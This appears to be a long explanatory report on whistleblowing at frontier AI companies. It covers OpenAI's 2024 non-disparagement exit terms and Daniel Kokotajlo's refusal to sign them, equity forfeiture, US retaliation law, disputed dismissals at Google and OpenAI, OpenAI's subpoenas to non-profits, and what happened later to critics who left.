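Under the release, a former employee could still give information to a government agency and take part in its investigations, though they waived any money that might result. A researcher who had seen OpenAI break the law could report it to a regulator, but could not tell a newspaper that the company was careless.

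In exchange, the employee kept only the units that had already vested. Companies quite often pay departing employees for their silence, for instance by offering severance pay that the law does not require. Someone who turns down such an offer loses nothing they already had, but an OpenAI employee who refused to sign stood to lose pay for work they had already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

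In practice, employees could have seven days to sign instead of the 60 in the letter. Vox reviewed two cases in which the termination documents expired after a week, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee asked for another week to study them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

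Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known person to refuse, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that several friends had signed on their last day without reading the whole document. The part about keeping their equity came at the top, and the ban on criticism came a couple of pages later.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished, he said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort guarding against risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and declined to sign the exit agreement.

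He and his wife discussed the decision for some time, consulted friends and took legal advice. They were almost persuaded that he should sign, keep the equity and criticise the company anyway, because OpenAI would look terrible if it sued a former employee over a blog post. He told Patel he imagined many others had reasoned this way. He did not know whether such agreements were standard, and he expected at most "a little news story". He was afraid throughout, above all of breaking the law by accident.

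On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders might compensate Kokotajlo, and another user, who was thinking of raising the money, asked how much he had given up. He answered that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When asked to clarify, he confirmed that he had given up about $85 for every $15 he still had.

He later valued the vested equity at roughly $1.7 million. If that was 85 percent of what the family had, their total was about $2 million, and they would have had about $300,000 without the equity. TIME estimated the equity at about $2 million, which by the same calculation would have left them around $350,000.

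By refusing, he kept his right to give an opinion, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing secrets. At the time he did not know how he would use that right, and wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention".

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Rumours of the agreement had circulated for years, but anyone who had signed it would have broken it by confirming them. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) described the terms and reported Kokotajlo's refusal to sign in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The sources and the spokesperson could both have been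 right, because OpenAI would rarely have needed to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signed.

Altman posted an apology the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, wrote that OpenAI had never used it, and said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

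On 22 May Vox published company documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed an exit letter containing the threat. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the employees' equity. Under those papers, OpenAI could cancel the units of a departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days, reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and decide who could take part in sales of equity. The threat in the exit letter therefore had a basis in the incorporation papers. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, though executives do sign long documents without reading every clause.

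On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing most of them from their promises not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI assured former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It sent the message to current staff too, and NBC Los Angeles (2024) quoted its apology that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be". OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

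It is unclear how many people regained their freedom to speak. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies, counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. OpenAI may have kept its word even so, since most people have little reason to announce that they can now criticise a former employer. But anyone still bound by the old terms would also be silent, because those terms would prevent them from saying so.

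### Whether Kokotajlo lost the money

Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his vested equity. AIWI reports that Piper later said OpenAI contacted him within three hours of her first article. The message of 23 May also explicitly covered people who had not signed. In his conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo contrasted his case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, for whom he assumed the company had felt no "need to walk it back". He also said his own leap had worked out better than he expected.

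Accounts that say he gave up $2 million therefore describe what he expected to lose. That expectation still matters for judging his motives, because he made the decision before OpenAI backed down. But his case, the best-known financial sacrifice in the field, is less useful for estimating what criticism costs, since he probably kept the money.

### Four kinds of financial loss

News reports about people who leave AI companies tend to run several kinds of loss together.

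| What the person may lose | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | The company cancels equity the employee has already earned, or threatens to | Kokotajlo at OpenAI |
| Unvested equity | The employee leaves before the date on which it would have become theirs | Coxon at Anthropic |
| The chance to sell | The former employee still owns the equity, but the company shuts them out of sales | A former OpenAI employee who refused the first agreement |
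| Future pay | The employee forgoes the salary and new equity that would have come with staying | Anyone who resigns from a well-paid job |

Suppose a company promises a researcher $4 million of equity over four years, and the researcher resigns after two, with $2 million vested and $2 million unvested. If the company then threatens to cancel the vested half, a headline might put the sacrifice at $4 million, even if the researcher later keeps and sells the vested shares. Anyone who resigns loses unvested equity and future pay, whatever their reason for leaving, so that loss isn't evidence of punishment. Cancelling vested equity or blocking its sale, however, can be a penalty for speaking out.

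While a company is private, staff depend on the sales it arranges, known as "tender offers", to turn their equity into cash. When one former OpenAI employee rejected the first exit agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity. According to Vox, it sent new documents under which people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Without signing, he would still have owned equity worth a great deal on paper, but would have had no obvious way to sell it.

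OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell shares at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. It did not promise never to exclude a critic, and Piper urged it to make that promise. Seven months later, Fortune (2024) reported the rules for a sale of up to $1.6 billion of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank. Former employees could take part, but if people offered more stock than SoftBank wanted, current staff would have priority over all former employees, not just critics.

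As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity, and he refused the company's offer to let some vest if he signed. Kokotajlo stressed to Patel that he was not certain of the details. If he was right, the company was offering Aschenbrenner something new, which is closer to ordinary severance than to the threat Kokotajlo faced, and Aschenbrenner probably did lose the money by refusing.

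### What Coxon gave up

The equity Coxon gave up when he left Anthropic had not vested. He had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before any of their equity vests. Axios wrote in a headline that he "gave up his equity" to leave, but he had no vested shares for the company to cancel or keep him from selling.

His first equity would have vested in early November 2026, two months after he left and shortly before Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. If his grant followed the common four-year pattern, an eighth of it would have vested then, in shares he could soon have begun to sell. He also gave up the rest of the grant and his future pay at one of the best-paying employers in the world. Axios did not report the grant's value, so any figure for his loss would be a guess.

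Coxon had earned his OpenAI equity in his previous job, and resigning from Anthropic did not affect it. He did put it at some risk by accusing OpenAI of recklessness, because a private company with discretion over share sales can use it against a former employee. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so to him. The equity would also probably lose value if governments acted on his warning and slowed the industry down, which counts against the view that he was promoting AI stocks.

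### What a forfeited sum proves

A warning deserves more trust when the person giving it has given up money for the right to speak. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI. He would have signed if he had cared only about money, and if he had also wanted attention, he could have signed and criticised the company anyway, as he was nearly persuaded to do.

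The sacrifice was smaller for Kokotajlo than it would have been for someone who expected to need a pension. He told Patel "It's not like we're poor", and said that the equity made basically no difference to his family's well-being. He also thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and asked himself whether extra money would matter after that. In mid-2024 he gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match human ability across the board by 2027, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Retirement savings are worth less to someone with those beliefs. His decision is therefore better evidence that he held them, since someone who was only pretending would have wanted the savings.

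Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is not evidence that his forecasts are right. People have given up fortunes for mistaken causes, and an engineer who thinks the risk is exaggerated may be just as sincere. The refusal also doesn't suggest that he was hiding a secret. As he said, he turned down the agreement to keep his options open.

Those who signed were not necessarily insincere either. Some had not read the clause, others may never have meant to obey it, and a person with debts may have needed the money. A user in the simeon_c thread asked whether someone who wants to do good should take the money and give it away. A small research group could pay several salaries for a few years with $1.7 million. Another user replied that a secret promise not to criticise a major AI company should disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo was likely to do such work. On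 that view, he was protecting his future usefulness. The reply is persuasive for someone whose value lies in being an independent critic, but much less so for an engineer who plans to leave the field.

The proposal to compensate him had a drawback. If funders reliably repaid people who refused such agreements, refusing would cost little and would be weaker evidence that a person meant what they said. But more people could afford to refuse, and companies would have less power over them. Compensation is probably still worthwhile, because the public learns more from critics who are free to speak, even if their sincerity is unproven, than from critics who stay silent.

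### Exit terms in 2026

OpenAI's withdrawal put pressure on its rivals. In July 2024, after public discussion of similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms. AIWI later described this commitment more narrowly, as a promise not to enforce the terms against employees who raise safety concerns.

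For 2026, AIWI draws on the January edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades companies. One measure scores companies out of ten on whether they have stated explicitly that their agreements cannot stop people from reporting safety concerns. Anthropic scored ten because it had done so. OpenAI and Google scored seven each. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. That lack of disclosure does not establish that they gag their staff. Even at a company that scored ten, readers would still need to check the contract a leaver receives.

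By then, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy, which it expanded in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the ban on retaliation legally binds the company, and notes that OpenAI's May 2024 promises did not prevent other developers from proposing the same terms.

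### How rising valuations change the price of leaving

OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Kokotajlo refused to sign, and $500 billion at the sale of staff equity in October 2025. If his estimate of $1.7 million reflected the earlier valuation, someone with the same stake who refused the old agreement after that sale would have risked losing around $10.6 million, before accounting for any dilution from new shares.

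The sums that employees received have also grown. In the SoftBank sale of late 2024, each participant could sell up to $10 million of stock. In October 2025 the limit was $30 million, and about 75 people reached it, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). More than 600 current and former employees took part, which works out at an average of about $11 million each, or roughly $8 million excluding those who reached the limit. The two-year rule for taking part gave a worried employee with eighteen months at the company an obvious reason to wait another six before saying anything.

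Early vesting reduces what employees give up by leaving. Nusca reported that OpenAI removed its six-month vesting cliff, so a new employee who leaves after four months can now keep part of their grant. With monthly vesting over four years, that employee would keep a twelfth of it, whereas Coxon kept none of his at Anthropic.

A stock market listing also weakens the company's hold over former employees. Once they can sell ordinary shares to anyone, the company can no longer pressure critics by threatening to shut them out of the next tender offer. Anthropic's staff are getting this freedom in stages, under the limits on sales that came with the November listing. An early employee who has sold a few million dollars of stock can afford to resign and hire a lawyer. A recent hire would find it much harder to leave, because most of their equity is still unvested and the daily share price shows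 how much they would give up.

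## Dismissal, legal pressure and the difficulty of proving retaliation

OpenAI put its threat against departing staff in writing, so the documents Vox published showed why someone leaving might lose their equity. The reason for a dismissal is harder to establish. A company that fires someone for criticizing it will rarely say so, and one that fires a critic for real misconduct may still appear to be retaliating.

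### The four elements of retaliation

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because the employee raised a concern. In the United States, many complaints about it go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency that investigates them under 25 different statutes. OSHA looks for the same four elements each time:

- A protected report. The employee did something the statute protects, such as reporting a hazard, helping a government agency or refusing to do illegal work.
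- Knowledge. Someone who made or influenced the employer's decision knew of the report, or suspected it.
- A harmful act. The employer dismissed, demoted, suspended or otherwise penalised the employee.
- A causal link. The employer did this because of the report.

The agency's manual for investigators gives the example of a roofer whose employer suspends her after she tells OSHA that it provides no fall protection. She can prove the report with a copy of it and the suspension with a letter. Proving that the employer knew about the report may take more work, but an email or a witness will often be enough, and investigators can sometimes infer it.

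The causal link is the hardest element to prove because it depends on why a manager made a decision. The employer holds most of the records and can usually cite another reason for the decision, since almost anyone who has worked somewhere for years has missed a deadline or annoyed a colleague. A suspension two days after a report looks suspicious, but an employee who already expects to lose their job also has a motive to file a report. To conclude that a complaint has merit, OSHA needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that the employer retaliated. That standard is somewhat lower than the one at a hearing, so an employee may convince an investigator and still lose before a judge.

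### "But for" and "contributing factor"

Statutes differ in how strong a causal link they require between a report and a dismissal. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab makes a legally protected report that her team skipped a safety test. Two months later her manager dismisses her, citing three missed deadlines. She obtains an email in which he complains about both the deadlines and the report. The evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that he would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone.

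Under the "but for" test, the engineer has to prove that she would probably still have her job if she had not made the report. The chance of that is only 40 percent, so she loses.

Under the "contributing factor" test, she has to prove only that the report played some part in the decision, and the email is enough to prove that. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts attach no percentage to that phrase, but it means much more than "probably". A 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway is unlikely to be enough, so she would probably win on the same facts.

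| Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | "But for" test | "Contributing factor" test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | She wins | She wins |
| 60 percent | She loses | She probably wins |
| 95 percent | She loses | She probably loses |

The tests give different results only in the middle row, but many real disputes fall there, because managers often have several reasons for a decision and rarely write them all down. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, describes a third test, between these two, that requires the report to have been a substantial factor in the decision.

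The harder test, "but for" causation, applies to the roofer. OSHA confirmed in *Discrimination Against Employees Exercising Rights* (2021) that the main federal workplace safety law requires it. The easier test applies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court settled what an employee must prove about an employer's motive under that act. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of UBS, a securities firm, and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor told him not to alienate them and later recommended removing him from the post, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS then fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals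 court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Treating an employee worse because of a report is enough, even if nobody bore a grudge. According to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*, Murray could have won even if UBS had sincerely believed he would be happier in a job that required no certification. That matters in AI companies, where a manager might move a worried researcher off a project out of kindness, or because the team works better without arguments. A company can still defend itself by showing that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report.

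### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

The best-known dispute of this kind in AI began in late 2020 at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for doing so, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would work towards a leaving date. She also sent colleagues an email that criticised the company's record on diversity.

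In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and objected to her email. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. The company maintained that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had not left enough time for internal review.

The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Google had dismissed her at all. The first element, a protected report, is also doubtful. A research paper on possible harms does not obviously qualify, but American law does protect complaints about discrimination, so the email may have been a better basis for a claim.

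Nobody disputes that Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about inequality and about what Google had done to Gebru. According to press reports at the time, she had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Gebru was treated.

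Both accounts of Mitchell's dismissal could be true. Under either test, it would help to know whether Google dismissed other employees who moved similar files but had not criticised anyone. Her case also shows a risk in preparing a claim, because an employee needs internal documents to prove the causal link, but copying them can give the employer an independent reason for dismissal.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

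Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. In October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations. Beiermeister opposed it, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that she also raised concerns about child safety.

OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal report. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* reported that the company also said her departure was unrelated to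 the issues she had raised.

The harmful act is beyond dispute, and OpenAI's leaders very probably knew her views, since opposing a launch means telling the people in charge of it. It is less clear whether she made a protected report. Objecting to an erotic chatbot as a bad idea is a policy disagreement. Warning that children could get access to it is closer to reporting a hazard, but the warning would be protected only if a statute covered it.

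On the causal link, the public record is two statements that contradict each other and a suggestive date. Several other facts would help:

- When the colleague complained, and whether that was before or after Beiermeister objected to the launch.
- Who investigated the complaint, and whether that person answered to anyone who wanted the product released.
- What OpenAI has done about similar complaints against executives who had not opposed a launch.
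- Whether anyone involved in the dismissal mentioned her opposition.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish these details, because they would expose the colleague, so its silence is weak evidence either way. An employer can also use a genuine complaint as an excuse, so even proof that the colleague was telling the truth would not completely rule out retaliation. Under the "but for" standard, that proof would probably defeat a claim. Under the "contributing factor" test, she could still win if someone had counted her opposition against her and OpenAI could not show convincingly that it would have fired her over the complaint alone.

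Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen protection for AI whistleblowers, argue that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. Other employees have to judge the risk from what they can see, and they saw an executive object and leave within weeks. But it would be a mistake to treat every such dismissal as retaliation. Someone who is right about product safety can also discriminate against colleagues, and an employer has to be able to act on that.

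### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

A frontier lab can't fire outside critics, but it can still put pressure on them through the courts. In the summer and autumn of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers served subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents, on at least seven non-profits. All had criticised or questioned the company's plan to move from non-profit control towards a more conventional business structure.

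The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused its leaders of turning it into a money-making company without his knowledge. In February 2025, Musk had offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. OpenAI had accused him of harassing it, and suspected that he or another competitor was backing some of its critics.

One recipient was Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency at frontier AI companies, and had submitted an amicus brief in Musk's case, an argument from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a separate subpoena of his own in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post highly critical of OpenAI, reproduces the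 nine requests that the company made. OpenAI wanted:

- Documents on any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and on any money from him.
- Documents on Encode's contacts and coordination with Musk, Meta, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in matters concerning OpenAI.
- The name of every funder, with amounts and dates.
- Everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance and structure.
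- Everything it had on SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI.
- Documents on any involvement by Musk in an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring.
- Documents on any bid to buy OpenAI.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, consisted of one person, its founder Tyler Johnston. It had organised that open letter, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures, and helped publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's history. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a process server came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma on 19 August while he was in California. Johnston and the Midas Project each received a 15-page subpoena. The subpoenas demanded information about the group's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance and structure, but did not mention SB 53.

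#### The recipients' account

Calvin believed that OpenAI had used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and that the request could arguably have been in good faith if OpenAI had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. He objected to the demand for private messages about a bill that legislators were still debating, including messages to former OpenAI employees. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had kept quiet until the governor signed SB 53 so that the dispute would not distract from the bill. Johnston said that he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money. His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

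The demand for correspondence was probably the most serious part for potential whistleblowers. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company. If the Midas Project had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned who had talked to its critics.

#### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a routine step in a lawsuit and carry no penalty. He argued that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. The other groups, he said, had campaigned against the restructuring like Musk, which raised the same questions about money and coordination. He said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate a narrower scope. As for the deputy, Kwon said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its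 usual vendor, and that he had been told someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, made the argument about funding more strongly. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she accused the groups of dodging the question of who paid for them and said their backers might own stakes in competitors. A company has a fair interest in knowing whether a rival is paying for a campaign against it, and the public might want to know too. But some of OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were thin. One was that the chair of a group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

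#### Whether the explanation holds

None of this was retaliation by the usual definition, because OpenAI did not employ the recipients. But the dispute over causation is much the same as in dismissal cases. OpenAI may have subpoenaed these groups to defend itself against Musk, because they had criticised it, or for both reasons.

Kwon's explanation works best for Encode, which had submitted a brief in the case. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had since campaigned with several of the recipients, said the brief stated who had funded it. He also pointed out that three of the other groups had not submitted one. Those three groups shared an opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI could reply that this opposition put them on Musk's side, but by that reasoning almost any critic of the restructuring would have been a legitimate target.

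The request about SB 53 is the hardest to explain. It covers everything on the bill and mentions Musk only as one example. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. But the company had urged the governor to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. The company therefore had its own reasons for wanting to see the correspondence of the bill's supporters.

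This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI set out to frighten people, though the burden on a one-person organisation is the same whatever the intent. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might be appropriate between giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at non-profits.

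Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He recalled that the company had corrected its mistake over the exit agreements in 2024. This time, Kwon defended the company's actions.

#### How it ended

Within weeks, in August 2025, the judge handling the exchange of evidence said the court was reconsidering its earlier permission for OpenAI's demands after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported at the end of that month that the judge had blocked further demands about Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it. The ruling covered some of the topics in the subpoenas, but not the requests about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance.

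Encode sent a formal objection and refused to hand over documents. Calvin said OpenAI never answered. In October, Kwon wrote that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest, adding, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Johnston had also avoided producing everything OpenAI asked for.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed his claims. The outcome did not settle whether OpenAI had been entitled to the documents.

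The groups kept most or all of their records private, but the episode still harmed them. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but he called the episode the most stressful period of his working life. Johnston applied for legal insurance afterwards and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An organisation that cannot get insurance has more reason to hesitate before publishing another critical report.

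### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

There are too few disputed departures from AI companies to calculate how often employers retaliate, so researchers have studied whistleblowers in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources, and recorded 58 details about it.

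Where the sources were unclear, the count is a range. The lower figure includes only the cases judged with confidence to have happened, and the higher figure adds the uncertain ones.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67 percent |
| Harassment | 27–37 percent |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30 percent |
| Death threats | 13–23 percent |
| Career suffered | 43–57 percent |
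| Little or no effect on career | 23–40 percent |
| Career benefited | 17–30 percent |

Between 17 and 20 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and harassment was more common than dismissal. Employers could easily identify most of the 30, because only four tried to stay anonymous and two of those four later lost their anonymity.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive. Many also had other motives; at least ten had a grudge, and eight hoped for money. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, might have acted for money alone. Because whistleblowers have an interest in sounding principled, Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had known the same facts and kept quiet. The low figure for money partly reflects a lack of opportunity, since only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that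 could have paid them. When a company calls a critic a disgruntled former employee, it may be right about the grudge, but the critic may still be sincere and correct.

### Why famous cases cannot give the true rate

The 60 percent retaliation rate in this sample is not a reliable estimate of the risk to an engineer who speaks out. The 30 people in the sample are well known, and retaliation is one of the things that makes a whistleblower well known. A newspaper is much more likely to write about an employee who reported fraud and lost her job than about one whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem.

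Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation, a true rate of 20 percent. Suppose also that 10 percent of those 200 become famous, but only 1 percent of the other 800 do. The list of famous whistleblowers will then contain 20 people who suffered retaliation and eight who did not. A random sample of any size from that list would have an expected retaliation rate of about 71 percent, more than three times the true rate.

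Other gaps could make the figure too low. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports eventually had some effect. An employee who complained, lost her job and signed a confidential settlement would not appear on any public list. The figure is probably still too high overall, but nobody can tell by how much without a record of ordinary reports, including those that managers handled well. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists were representative, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

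The label "unjust" dismissal in the dataset is also a researcher's judgement based on published sources, not a court's finding. Some of those employers presumably had their own explanations, as Google and OpenAI did, and a judge applying the "but for" test might have accepted them. Even a reliable rate would not show why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, because some people who object to a product would lose their jobs for unrelated reasons even if employers retaliated against most objectors.

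## Careers and private lives afterwards

Roughly half of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered career damage. The best-known people who gave warnings when they left frontier AI companies have mostly fared better professionally. Several had new jobs in AI within months, and a few now run their own organisations. They have said much less in public about their private lives.

### Twelve people who left

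The table lists twelve of them in the order they left. The last column gives each person's latest publicly reported position, with its date.

| Person and role | Left | What they said | Next work | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, co-led Google's AI ethics team | December 2020, disputed dismissal | Google fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute | Running the institute (2025) |
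| Margaret Mitchell, co-led the same team | February 2021, dismissed | Google had mistreated Gebru | Joined the AI company Hugging Face | Chief ethics scientist there (2025) |
| William Saunders, OpenAI research engineer | February 2024 | Companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe | Interviews and Senate testimony | Anthropic (2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI forecaster | April 2024 | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project | Executive director there (2026) |
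| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI researcher | April 2024, dismissed | OpenAI's security was too weak | Published essays on AI progress and founded an investment firm | Running the firm (2025) |
| Jan Leike, co-led OpenAI's superalignment team | May 2024 | Safety had taken second place to products | Joined Anthropic | Leading alignment research there (2025) |
| Carroll Wainwright, OpenAI alignment researcher | June 2024 | His faith in OpenAI's non-profit structure had "significantly waned" | Technical job at an organisation he has not named | Same job (2026) |
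| Miles Brundage, OpenAI policy adviser | October 2024 | No frontier lab was ready for human-level AI | Independent policy research | Heading AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies (2026) |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher | November 2024 | The pace of AI development terrified him | Independent writing on AI safety | Same work (2025) |
| Mrinank Sharma, led safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | The world was "in peril" | Planned to study poetry | None announced when he left |
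| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | February 2026 | Advertising in chatbots could manipulate people | Academic fellowship at Harvard | Junior fellow there (February 2026) |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic pretraining researcher | September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives | Interviews and public events | Public speaking (November 2026) |

OpenAI has denied that it dismissed Aschenbrenner for raising security concerns.

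Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's use of copyrighted text, died in San Francisco in November 2024, aged 26. The city's medical examiner found that he died by suicide. In February 2025 the examiner's office published its report, and the police closed the case. His parents dispute the finding and have sued the city for records. His death is not evidence of how speaking out affects whistleblowers.

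The twelve people in the table are easy to follow partly because they remained prominent. The seven who signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name are a slightly fairer sample because they are included for signing, whatever happened to them later. AIWI followed up on them in 2026. Besides Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, the group includes Daniel Ziegler, who works at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton, executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Neel Nanda, the only named signatory working at Google DeepMind in 2024, was still there and led a team that studies the inner workings of AI models. Ramana Kumar's employer is unknown, but he leads an open-source project that uses mathematical proof to check programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

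At least six of the seven therefore had a technical or leadership job about two years after signing. Not all of them had risked much; Ziegler, for example, had left OpenAI in 2021, three years before the letter. The four who signed anonymously while still working at OpenAI probably had the most to lose, but outsiders cannot follow their careers.

### Working for a rival

Leike criticised OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks, which The Verge Today described as no surprise. Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic too. Few industries offer critics this option. A nurse who reports her hospital may make every other hospital in the region wary of her, but an AI safety researcher who says that OpenAI neglects safety makes a competitor that advertises its own caution look better.

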